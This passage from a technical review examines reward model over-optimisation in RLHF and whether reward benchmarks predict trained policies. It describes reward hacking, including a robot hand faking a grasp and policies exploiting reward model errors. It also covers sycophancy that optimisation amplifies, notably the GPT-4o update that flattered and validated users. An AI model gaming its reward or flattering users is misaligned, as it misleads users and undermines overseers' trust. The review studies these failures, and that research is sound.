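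The experiment also does not cover the gap between what people choose and what they want. Gao and colleagues mention a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. Even if its reward model had predicted the labels perfectly, the hand could still have learned the wrong behaviour.

### Best-of-k curves on checkable questions

Questions with known answers avoid the first problem, since a program checks which answers are correct. For every k from 1 to 32, Frick and colleagues took k of PPE's 32 answers to each question, selected the one a reward model scored highest, and plotted how often it was correct. With a perfect reward model, the curve could only rise as k increased, because a larger sample is more likely to contain a correct answer.

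On the programming questions, many of the reward models over-optimised, meaning that the programs they selected got worse as k grew. Pairwise accuracy helps explain some of these declines. InternLM2-7B-Reward scored the correct program above the incorrect one in only 44% of pairs, so its selections would be expected to get worse from the start. That would be a failure to recognise good code rather than over-optimisation in the stricter sense, in which quality rises before it falls.

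Averaged over the five question sets and the four language models that wrote the answers, the results were:

| Reward model | Highest point on the curve | At k = 32 | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 67.1% | 64.2% | 2.9 |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.4% | 56.6% | 3.8 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 60.1% | 55.7% | 4.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7B | 58.3% | 53.1% | 5.3 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 52.9% | 3.8 |
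| Always picks the longer answer | 49.4% | 39.0% | 10.4 |

These drops probably overstate over-optimisation. The highest point of a noisy curve is partly luck, and a curve can never end above its own maximum, so even a reward model with no tendency to over-optimise would show some drop. The ordering is still informative, with the length rule far worse than any trained model.

Best-of-32 is also a mild test, because its KL divergence is only 2.5, well short of the peak in the worked example above. Frick and colleagues consider this similar to the shift that PPO produces, but the gold-model experiment showed that equal KL divergence doesn't imply equal optimisation pressure.

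Liu and colleagues report that two newer models, the 8B Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 and its experimental variant, outperformed every other model in their best-of-n tests. A higher best-of-n curve means better results for anyone using the model at the values of n tested, but it doesn't show where the curve would turn down.

### How much optimisation the preference data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the gold-model experiment with current open models to see how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. The gold model was Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward. The proxies started from Qwen3 base models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and were trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The team then selected among up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts.

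They also derived an upper limit on the gain. If true quality has a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the KL budget is $K$, and there are $M$ comparisons, then

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ exceeds the logarithm, moving the policy further can't raise the limit. Doubling the preference data raises the useful budget by only about 0.7, the logarithm of 2.

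The measured peaks followed this pattern closely. For the smallest proxy, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, while a straight line in $M$ explained 57.1%. A curve based on $\log M$ did almost as well, at 99.0%, and slightly better when the labels were noisy, so the exact shape is less certain than the steeply diminishing returns. Every extra 300 comparisons also added a new prompt, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of more labels from that of more varied prompts.

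The experiment uses the released reward model as the judge and optimises against small reward models trained for the experiment. The result therefore doesn't show how far a developer can safely optimise a policy against Skywork-Reward-V2 or the Nemotron model itself.

### KL penalties and early stopping

Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point. A stronger penalty made training settle at a shorter distance but did not improve the gold score at that distance, so it worked much like stopping early. It did raise the proxy score, which widened the gap between the two scores. The researchers caution that the result may be sensitive to the training settings.

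Early stopping takes fewer resources, but the developer can't judge when to stop from the reward model's score, which keeps rising after the gold score peaks. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) gives an example from training on rubrics, which are written lists of criteria for an answer. On difficult health questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600, the proxy score had reached 72%, the gold score had fallen from its peak, and the gap between them had grown from 29 to 44 points. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

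Only an independent measure of quality would have revealed either peak. In practice that means asking people to compare answers from successive versions of the policy, or using an evaluator that doesn't share the reward model's errors.

Over-optimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes work in which DPO and related methods deteriorate at high KL divergence.

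### Ensembles and the errors they share

If reward models make different mistakes, an answer that exploits one model's mistakes should score poorly with the others. Coste and colleagues (2024) tested ensembles that combine the models' scores by taking the average, the lowest score, or the average minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods substantially reduced over-optimisation, especially when the preference labels were noisy. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that ensembles helped more when their members came from separately pretrained language models than when they differed only in fine-tuning. Even these more diverse ensembles did not eliminate over-optimisation, because all their members shared some flaws.

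Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, review both results and explain the limit mathematically. Treat each reward model's score as true quality plus an error with variance 1, and let $\rho$ again be the correlation between two models' errors. For $J$ models, the error variance of the average is 1 divided by the effective number of independent models, whose formula appeared earlier:

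$$\text{error variance of the average} = \frac{1}{J} + \frac{J-1}{J}\rho, \qquad \text{expected disagreement} = \frac{J-1}{J}(1-\rho)$$

The two quantities add up to 1. Whatever part of the error doesn't appear as disagreement stays in the average, where a policy can exploit it. If the error variance of the average is $v$ and the errors have no heavy tails, the best of $K$ answers by average score will on average be overrated by at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$. For four reward models and $K = 32$:

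| Correlation $\rho$ | Error variance of the average | Disagreement | Limit on overrating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.32 |
| 0.5 | 0.63 | 0.38 | 2.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.93 | 0.08 | 2.53 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 2.63 |

The reward models in the bottom row agree perfectly and offer no more protection than one model. Low disagreement can therefore be a bad sign, and penalising disagreement does not address a mistake that every model makes. Detecting such a mistake takes evidence beyond the scores, such as human labels or a program that checks correctness, because an answer that every model overrates scores like a good one.

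The reward models in an ensemble share errors because they share training data, base models and sources of labels. ArmoRM, Skywork-Reward and URM are so closely related that they would make a poor ensemble.

Afrin and Shihab also measured the effect on older open reward models. A panel of four, built on three different base models, was equivalent to about 1.5 independent models. In best-of-32 selection among answers from two small language models, using four reward models instead of one reduced the overrating of the selected answer by 33% and 46%, but reduced its shortfall from the best available answer by only 10% and 16%.

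The figure of 1.5 may be too low because the team measured errors against another reward model, whose own mistakes look like errors that the whole panel shares. A second test avoided this by using school mathematics problems with known answers. With up to 32 answers to choose from, five reward models together picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did on average (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8). No other way of combining scores clearly beat a plain average. However, the language model solved only 3% of these problems, so there were few correct answers to find.

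### Fresh preference data

Retraining the reward model on fresh comparisons, as Bai and colleagues did, is the most direct way to address the problem of unfamiliar answers, because the model then trains on the kind of answer it has to score.

Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. Suppose developers split a total distance $d$ into $k$ equal rounds and retrain the reward model before each one. If every round has the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and the distances add up, the total is

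$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \log\frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d) + \beta d \log k$$

In the earlier reinforcement learning example, a single round reached a gold score of 1.8 at $d = 4.5$. Two rounds over the same distance would reach 3.0, and four would reach 4.3. Each doubling of the number of rounds adds the same amount, so each further retraining helps less. The gain comes entirely from the $\beta$ term, so retraining doesn't help with lucky noise.

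This is a calculation, not an experiment, and its assumptions are optimistic. A policy that has already improved may have less left to gain in later rounds. The 2026 survey also reports that repeated retraining slows over-optimisation, but with diminishing returns.

New comparisons are most useful if they include very good answers. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of training depends much more on a reward model's accuracy among the highest-quality answers than on its average accuracy. An improved policy produces more of these answers, which a fixed set of older comparisons is likely to lack.

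### How optimisation amplifies sycophancy

Sycophancy, the habit of endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong, is a well-documented example of a flaw that optimisation can magnify. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when this happens. Let $g$ be 1 if an answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. For the exact solution with KL penalty $\beta$, the change in the share of sycophantic answers to a prompt is

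$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\ e^{r/\beta}\big)}{\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\beta}\big]}$$

where both the covariance and the average are over answers from the original policy. Sycophancy increases if sycophantic answers have a higher average value of $e^{r/\beta}$ than corrections do. When optimisation is weak, this reduces to a comparison of average scores. As it gets stronger, the highest-scoring answers count for more and more.

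Suppose the original policy endorses a false belief in 30% of its answers. The first two rows below assume that every sycophantic answer scores 0.5 above every correction. The last two assume that 95% of sycophantic answers score 0.5 below the corrections and 5% score 3 above them:

| Scores of sycophantic answers | $\beta$ | Share of sycophantic answers after training |
|---|---|---|
| All slightly higher | 1 | 41% |
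| All slightly higher | 0.1 | 98% |
| Mostly lower, a few much higher | 5 | 29% |
| Mostly lower, a few much higher | 1 | 40% |

In the last two rows, the reward model gives corrections a higher average score and ranks them higher in 95% of mixed pairs, so it would appear resistant to sycophancy on a benchmark. Weak optimisation reduces sycophancy slightly, but stronger optimisation increases it. Best-of-n behaves similarly, because a larger n gives more weight to the top of the score distribution.

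The size of the shift also depends on how often the original policy gives each kind of answer. A policy that almost never endorses the false belief changes little under moderate optimisation pressure.

Shapira and colleagues trace sycophancy to the preference data. If the people who label answers tend to favour agreement, the reward model can learn to reward it. In their experiments, sycophantic answers often received the higher reward, and this changed behaviour in every configuration they considered. They also derive the smallest penalty on agreement that would keep sycophancy from rising.

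### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. On Sunday OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version.

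OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The GPT-4o update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, and the model's memory of earlier conversations may have made the sycophancy worse in some cases. OpenAI had earlier said in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) that the update focused too much on short-term feedback.

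Before release, the new model's scores on OpenAI's standard test sets were fine, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody had been asked to look for sycophancy and no release test measured it. OpenAI released the model on the strength of the favourable numbers despite the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision.

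It is unclear whether this was over-optimisation in the strict sense. OpenAI published no curve showing how quality changed during training, and its explanation concerns a change in the reward, not how hard the company optimised it. The same update might have caused trouble even with light optimisation. The episode fits the mechanism Shapira and colleagues describe, in which a reward that favours agreement makes agreement more common.

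The A/B test was also a weak safeguard because it measured, among other things, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn those ratings should do well on them whether or not its answers have improved. OpenAI has since said that it will add tests for sycophancy and block a release over behavioural problems even when A/B results look good.

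## Whether benchmark scores predict the trained model

The GPT-4o update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, which evaluated the finished policy. A reward model benchmark is further removed from the user, because it tests the reward model before any policy is trained with it. Such a benchmark has predictive validity if reward models that score higher on it produce better policies.

Checking whether benchmark scores predict the trained model's performance is expensive, because each data point requires training a policy with a different reward model and then evaluating that policy. The experiments so far therefore cover few reward models, and their results depend heavily on which ones the researchers picked.

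### Nine reward models and 12,190 votes

Frick and colleagues checked PPE by training nine policies and letting the public judge them:

1. They took 7,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, 500 from a general knowledge test and 500 from a mathematics test.
2. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote 16 answers to each prompt.
3. Each of nine reward models scored the answers. Its highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and an answer at a randomly drawn rank became the rejected one. The drawn ranks were the same for every reward model.
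4. They trained a copy of the language model with DPO on each set of 8,000 pairs.
5. The nine policies went onto Chatbot Arena for six days in September 2024, together with untuned models, and collected 12,190 votes.

| Reward model | Agreement with PPE votes | Spearman correlation across systems | Correct answer scored higher | Arena score of the policy (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 69% | 1216 (1206–1226) |
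| Athene-RM-8B | 64.6% | 0.91 | 62% | 1209 (1199–1219) |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1% | 0.76 | 60% | 1204 (1194–1212) |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 64% | 1200 (1191–1209) |
| ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 60.6% | 0.89 | 61% | 1189 (1181–1198) |
| None (untuned model) | – | – | – | 1178 (1168–1187) |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 62.4% | 0.88 | 61% | 1176 (1166–1185) |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 56% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
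| InternLM2-20B-Reward | 61.0% | 0.76 | 63% | 1173 (1163–1182) |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3% | 0.86 | 61% | 1172 (1163–1180) |

The best policy leads the untuned model by 38 points, which corresponds to winning about 55% of battles against it. This lead is three quarters of the gap between the untuned model and the 70B version of the same language model, which scored 1228. Four policies, including both trained with Skywork models, ended 2 to 6 points below the untuned model. These differences are within the margin of error, so training on those four reward models' choices had no measurable effect.

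Accuracy on human votes predicted the Arena scores best, with a correlation of 0.77. Accuracy on questions with checkable answers predicted them less well, and Spearman's and Kendall's correlations across systems predicted almost nothing. The 27B Skywork model ranked systems better than any other reward model, but the policy trained with it finished near the bottom. This makes sense because DPO learns from individual choices, where averaging can't offset mistakes. Scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the Arena scores, so a developer who used it to choose among these nine reward models would have done worse than choosing at random.

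Frick and colleagues also found that a reward model's score on its weakest category of prompts predicted the outcome better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They suggest that a policy in training can exploit a weakness in any one domain.

### What a correlation over nine models is worth

A correlation has a confidence interval like any other estimate. The usual method, due to the statistician Ronald Fisher, converts the correlation $r$ to a scale on which its error is roughly a bell curve:

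$$z = \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95\% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of reward models, and $r = (e^{2z}-1)/(e^{2z}+1)$ converts the ends of the interval back. For a correlation of 0.77 over nine models, $z$ is 1.02, the interval on that scale runs from 0.22 to 1.82, and the correlation could be anywhere from 0.22 to 0.95. The same correlation would mean more with more reward models:

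| Reward models | 95% interval for a correlation of 0.77 |
|---|---|
| 6 | −0.11 to 0.97 |
| 9 | 0.22 to 0.95 |
| 17 | 0.46 to 0.91 |
| 30 | 0.57 to 0.88 |
| 113 | 0.68 to 0.84 |

The PPE experiment shows that accuracy on votes probably has some predictive value, but not how much.

Even that interval is somewhat optimistic, because Frick and colleagues compared dozens of combinations of measure and prompt category and reported the strongest. Among 20 unrelated measures with no predictive value, the best would typically still show a correlation of about 0.6 over nine models. The correlation with the Arena scores also depends on the choice of prompts. It is 0.71 for the accuracies in the table above and 0.79 for accuracy on coding prompts alone.

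However, Frick and colleagues picked popular reward models that did well on RewardBench, because these are the hardest to tell apart. Correlations shrink when all the candidates are about equally good, so the same measure would probably have shown a stronger correlation across a more varied group.

The problem is worse for Personalized RewardBench, the benchmark built on individual users' wishes. Ma and colleagues report Spearman correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 between its scores and downstream results, apparently over six reward models. Six is the only number of models from four to nine that can produce both values without ties. With six models, a Spearman correlation must reach 0.89 to be significant at the 5% level, and two unrelated rankings would give a correlation at least as far from zero as 0.37 about half the time. The reported correlations are therefore not evidence either way on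 whether the benchmark predicts downstream results.

### Similar accuracy, different policies

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, got round the shortage of data points by manufacturing them. They trained ten reward models from the same base and the same preference pairs, but randomly flipped a different share of the labels for each. Every reward model then took a turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gives 90 combinations. For each, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the share of the possible improvement that its policy achieved:

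$$\text{share} = \frac{J(\pi) - J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_0)}$$

$J$ is a policy's average gold score, $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\pi$ is the policy optimised against the proxy, and $\pi^*$ is the policy optimised against the gold reward with the same settings. If the starting policy averages 1.0, the gold-trained policy 3.0 and the proxy-trained policy 2.2, proxy training achieves 60% of the gain from gold training. The remaining 40% is the policy regret.

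Accuracy correlated with this share at 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for PPO. Squaring these figures shows that accuracy accounted for 57% of the variation under best-of-n and 41% under PPO. Reward models with nearly the same accuracy often produced policies with quite different regret. (The 90 combinations come from only ten reward models, so these correlations are also less certain than 90 points would suggest.)

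In the simplest case, accuracy would settle the matter. If the proxy's only errors were the independent, bell-shaped noise from the section on over-optimisation, the share of the possible improvement under best-of-n would depend only on the accuracy $a$:

$$\text{share} = \sin\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

If a reward model's errors behave like noise, an accuracy of 60% should yield 31% of the possible improvement, 75% should yield 71%, and 90% should yield 95%. Wen and colleagues compared their best-of-n results with these predictions and found clear outliers. The gold score hardly fell for any proxy as n grew when one reward model served as gold, but it fell for nearly all of them when another did. The accuracies were similar in both cases, but accuracy measures only how many errors a proxy makes, regardless of where they occur.

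They also looked for better ways to measure accuracy. For PPO, the most predictive test pairs compared one of the best answers with a middling one. For best-of-n, which optimises less strongly, pairs of a middling and a poor answer were more predictive. The PPO result supports the argument in *Chasing the Tail* that accuracy among the best answers matters most. Using five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlations slightly, from about 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and to 0.67 for PPO. Calibration error had almost no predictive value (correlations of 0.17 and 0.06).

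Even when the test matched the task, the correlation could be weak. Accuracy on mathematics prompts correlated with best-of-n results in mathematics at 0.61, but with PPO results at only 0.15. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompts influence one another during PPO because they all update the same policy.

### RewardBench 2 against best-of-n and PPO

Malik and colleagues tested far more reward models, at least for best-of-n, where they used 113. They sampled 16 answers to each prompt from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that the Allen Institute for AI had fine-tuned on example answers. The prompts came from seven tests of mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and general chat. For each prompt, the team graded the answer that each reward model rated highest.

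RewardBench 2 scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results on the seven tests. The 95% interval runs from 0.82 to 0.91, or somewhat wider, since many of the 113 reward models share a base model and training data. The factuality domain predicted the average result best, and the mathematics domain predicted results in mathematics and code well. The focus and ties domains predicted little, perhaps because none of the seven tests requires those skills.

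Malik and colleagues also tried stronger language models, but too many of the models' 16 answers were correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish. The correlation of 0.87 therefore applies to best-of-n with a language model that often fails, and the benchmark may predict performance less well when the model usually succeeds.

The PPO results look very different. The team trained the same Tulu model against 17 reward models and averaged each policy's scores over nine tests. The starting policy scored 54.1, and a version trained with DPO on the Tulu preference data scored 60.3.

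| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 result | Result after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same origin as the policy, matching prompts | 9 | 49.8–68.5 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| The same, but with flipped training labels | 3 | 6.1–41.4 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tulu base, but only Skywork training data | 2 | 65.8–67.1 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.5–72.6 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

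In the first row, a gap of almost 19 points in benchmark score made no visible difference to the trained policy. The reward model with the lowest score in that group even produced a slightly better policy than the one with the highest. The three reward models in the last row had the highest benchmark scores and were also the best at picking answers in best-of-16, but PPO training with them barely improved on the starting policy.

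Over all 17 runs, benchmark score and PPO result correlate at 0.72. Without the three reward models that Malik and colleagues deliberately spoiled, the correlation over the remaining 14 runs is −0.72. The benchmark therefore detects broken reward models, but it can mislead a developer choosing among working ones.

The team blames the poor results on a mismatch between the reward model and the policy, in either the base model or the training prompts. Repeating the runs with a weaker KL penalty didn't close the gap, and the original RewardBench, RM-Bench and both halves of PPE show the same pattern. One of the three Llama-based reward models was trained on exactly the Tulu data, so the base model is the more likely cause in its case. That mismatch is not large, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct descend from the same pretrained model.

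But a shared origin doesn't guarantee a gain and isn't always necessary for one. In the PPE experiment, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B started from the same model that served as the policy and brought no gain, while InternLM2-7B-Reward came from an unrelated family and produced one of the better policies. That experiment used DPO, so origin may matter only with PPO, or only in the setup of these 17 runs. Malik and colleagues didn't try the reverse case of a Tulu-based reward model with a Llama Instruct policy.

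### Why a perfectly ordered reward model can teach slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also uses their size. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that this difference can make a perfectly accurate reward model a bad choice. The reward variance also matters. This is the variance of the scores over the answers the policy tends to write, and it equals half the average squared difference between the scores of two such answers.

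Take a prompt with three possible answers, one poor, one fair and one good, with true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. If the policy has a separate adjustable weight for each answer, its true quality at the start of training improves at the rate

$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(r_i - \bar r)(g_i - \bar g)$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of answer $i$, $r_i$ its score, $g_i$ its true quality, and $\bar r$ and $\bar g$ are the policy's averages. Now compare three invented reward models on two policies. The weaker policy writes the poor and the fair answer 49.5% of the time each and the good one 1% of the time. The stronger policy writes the poor answer 1% of the time and the others 49.5% each. The last two columns give the speed of improvement in multiples of the slowest case:

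| Reward model | Poor | Fair | Good | Pairs in the right order | Weaker policy | Stronger policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.02 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 1 | 45 |
| Y | 0 | 0.98 | 1 | 3 of 3 | 45 | 1 |
| Z | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 2 of 3 | 46 | −5 |

Reward models X and Y both have perfect accuracy and the same range of scores. X trains the weaker policy poorly because that policy mostly writes two answers that X scores almost equally, so it gets almost no signal. For the stronger policy, X works better than Y by the same factor that Y works better than X for the weaker one. A benchmark that ignores the policy therefore can't show which reward model to use.

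The weaker policy improves 46 times as fast under Z as under X, even though Z makes a mistake. If training continued indefinitely, the policy would get stuck on the fair answer under Z but eventually reach the good one under X. But training runs are short, often only a few passes over the prompts, so the less accurate reward model can produce the better policy. With the stronger policy, quality falls from the start under Z.

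Razin and colleagues prove the general version for language models. The time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance, so cutting the variance 1,000-fold raises this lower limit tenfold. The limit applies to both the true reward and the reward model's score. They also prove, for the simplified kind of policy in the example, that a less accurate reward model can train a policy faster and that the best reward model depends on the policy.

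Multiplying all scores by a positive constant changes their variance but not how the reward model ranks responses, so variance should be compared across reward models only after their scores are put on a common scale. GRPO should also weaken the effect of variance, because it rescales the scores within each group of responses.

For their main experiment, the team trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, with ArmoRM standing in for true preference. Five reward models differed in how many of their training pairs came from the policy itself, with the rest taken from stored answers in UltraFeedback. A sixth kept ArmoRM's exact order but squeezed the differences between scores. After normalisation:

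| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on stored answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs from the policy | 0.63 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Half from the policy | 0.56 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| None from the policy | 0.31 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| ArmoRM's order, squeezed | 0.11 | 100% | 100% |
| ArmoRM itself | 0.26 | 100% | 100% |

The squeezed reward model raised true reward much more slowly than less accurate reward models did. For the first couple of passes over the data, training on a proxy raised true reward more than training on ArmoRM directly. Longer training reversed this, because true reward levelled off sooner with the proxies and sometimes fell.

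After one pass, reward variance correlated with the gain in true reward at 0.83, accuracy at −0.40, and an average of the two at 0.94. These correlations cover six reward models, so they need the same caution as the others in this section. The interval for 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The correlation for accuracy is negative partly because the six include the squeezed model, which the team built to illustrate its argument. Razin and colleagues say that accuracy isn't harmful, and that accurate reward models usually produce a larger gain in quality for the same KL divergence.

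A second experiment used four public reward models with RewardBench scores from 65.4 to 90.9 and several starting policies from the Pythia and Llama 3.2 families. Which reward model raised true reward the most depended on the starting policy. RM-Gemma-2B, which had the lowest RewardBench score, had the highest variance for every policy. Training with it produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was too inaccurate for true reward to rise along with that score.

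The two research groups disagree about whether testing a reward model on the policy's own answers better predicts how the trained model will turn out. Razin and colleagues found that reward models did poorly at training the policy when they had high accuracy on stored answers but low accuracy on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues found that drawing the test answers from the policy didn't reliably improve prediction. The difference may come from how they made their reward models. Wen and colleagues flipped labels at random, which degrades a reward model more or less everywhere, so the damage shows up on any set of answers. Razin and colleagues instead varied which answers the reward models were trained on, which is more realistic because real reward models also differ in this way.

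Best-of-n avoids the variance problem because it uses only the order of scores within a prompt. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n. Standard DPO also ignores the size of the margins between scores, which may partly explain why accuracy was a fairly good predictor in the PPE experiment.

### Errors that do no harm

In April 2026 most of the same team published a sequel. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, ask which of a reward model's errors actually affect training, and sort them by their effect on true reward:

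- Some errors hardly matter. If an answer's wrong score is still below the policy's average at the start, training will generally push that answer down anyway. An error on an answer that the policy almost never writes also has a negligible effect over a limited amount of training.
- Some errors help. A mediocre answer that the policy writes often can attract probability at the expense of a better but rarer one, and training can stall there for an arbitrarily long time. Scoring the mediocre answer too low removes the trap.
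- Harmful errors include the familiar overrating of a bad answer that the policy then learns to produce. Overrating a bad answer more mildly can also slow training down, because the policy lingers on it.

A reward model's error can help training. Suppose a policy writes the poor answer 60% of the time, the fair one 39% and the good one 1%, and the scores equal the true qualities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The average score is 0.205. Training changes each answer's weight in proportion to its probability times its advantage, which is its score minus the average. That product is 0.39 × 0.295, or 0.115, for the fair answer and 0.01 × 0.795, or 0.008, for the good one, so the fair answer gains weight 14 times as fast. If the reward model wrongly scores the fair answer at 0, which ordinary accuracy would count as a mistake, the average drops to 0.01, the fair answer loses weight and only the good one gains.

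The theory covers a single prompt, a simplified policy and exact gradients. In practice, a reward model that does not reward middling answers can also leave the policy with nothing to learn from if good answers are too rare to appear in its samples.

Shang and colleagues turn the categories into harm-aware versions of accuracy, which account for how much a wrong ranking would hurt a particular policy in training. In experiments with Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these measures usually correlated better with the trained policy's performance than ordinary accuracy did. The correlations were still weak in some settings, so even a measure designed with knowledge of the policy and the training algorithm doesn't yet predict the outcome reliably. This suggests that choosing better test questions wouldn't be enough to fix existing benchmarks.

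### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

Generative reward models offer something else to check, because they write out a justification. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, compared two of them: RRM-32B, a specialised judge, and Qwen3-14B, a general language model. The benchmarks could hardly tell them apart, but their stated reasons differed a great deal. The last three columns give the share of correct verdicts with unsound reasons:

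| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | RewardBench 2 accuracy (pairwise) | PPE preference accuracy | Unsound, HelpSteer3 | Unsound, RewardBench 2 | Unsound, PPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 74.1% | 87.9% | 65.2% | 40.0% | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| RRM-32B | 74.7% | 88.5% | 65.1% | 59.0% | 36.7% | 62.4% |

The team then used each judge to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. Reward rose steadily in both runs. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, but the average score of the policy trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

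In one example, a user is upset about a failed presentation. The better answer is kind and the worse one is clinical, and the judge picks the kind answer because it has bullet points. A benchmark counts this choice as correct, but using the same judge in training could teach the policy to write bullet points.

Lai and colleagues have Gemini-3-Pro write a reference explanation for each pair, list the factors that decide it, and check whether the judge's own explanation identifies them. Their stricter score counts a correct verdict only if its explanation passes this check. On the PPE pairs, this lowers Qwen3-14B from 65.2% to 41.1% and RRM-32B from 65.1% to 24.5%, a gap that ordinary accuracy does not show. They also train judges with this check as part of the reward. Their 14B judge matches the PPE accuracy of one rewarded only for correct verdicts (65.7%), but its rate of unsound reasons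 is 26.9% rather than 45.7%. They report that policies trained with such judges are consistently better.

The collapse is a counterexample, but it comes from one pair of judges that differ in size and training as well as in their reasons, so it can't establish the cause. A judge's written justification may also not be what produced its verdict. The check treats Gemini-3-Pro's explanations as correct, which favours judges that reason like Gemini. Gemini-3-Pro itself has by far the lowest rate of unsound reasons, between 1.6% and 5.6%. This kind of test can't be applied to scalar reward models, because they give no reasons.

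### Screening reward models and choosing between them

A good argument for accuracy benchmarks is that they take little time and compute. Malik and colleagues can run an 8B reward model through RewardBench 2 in about 8 minutes on modern hardware, while Frick and colleagues needed nine training runs and six days of public voting to get nine data points. For best-of-n, accuracy is close to the property a developer wants, and a correlation of 0.87 is high enough to act on. Benchmarks also reliably catch broken reward models. The reward model that scored 6.1 on RewardBench 2 lowered its policy's score from 54.1 to 38.0, which a few minutes of testing would have prevented.

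These findings don't support running PPO with whichever reward model tops the leaderboard. In Malik and colleagues' experiment, following that rule would have meant choosing the third-worst of 17 reward models, ahead only of two with flipped labels. They recommend instead using a high-scoring reward model's data and training method on a base model related to one's own policy. This advice fits their results, but it is less useful to a developer who can't afford to train a reward model.

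The Llama-based reward models were better at recognising good answers, as best-of-16 sampling showed, so one could argue that the benchmark measured their quality correctly and the training setup was at fault. But that distinction doesn't help a developer who wants a better policy.

A compromise that takes fewer resources is to shortlist reward models with a benchmark, then choose among them by testing on the actual policy. Scoring a few thousand of the policy's answers with each candidate shows its reward variance, and a few hundred human comparisons of those answers give a rough estimate of its accuracy on them. With 400 comparisons, the standard error at 70% accuracy is 2.3 percentage points, which is small enough to rule out a weak candidate but too large to separate two close ones. The remaining option for close candidates is to do a short training run with each and have the results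 judged by people or by an evaluator not used in the training.
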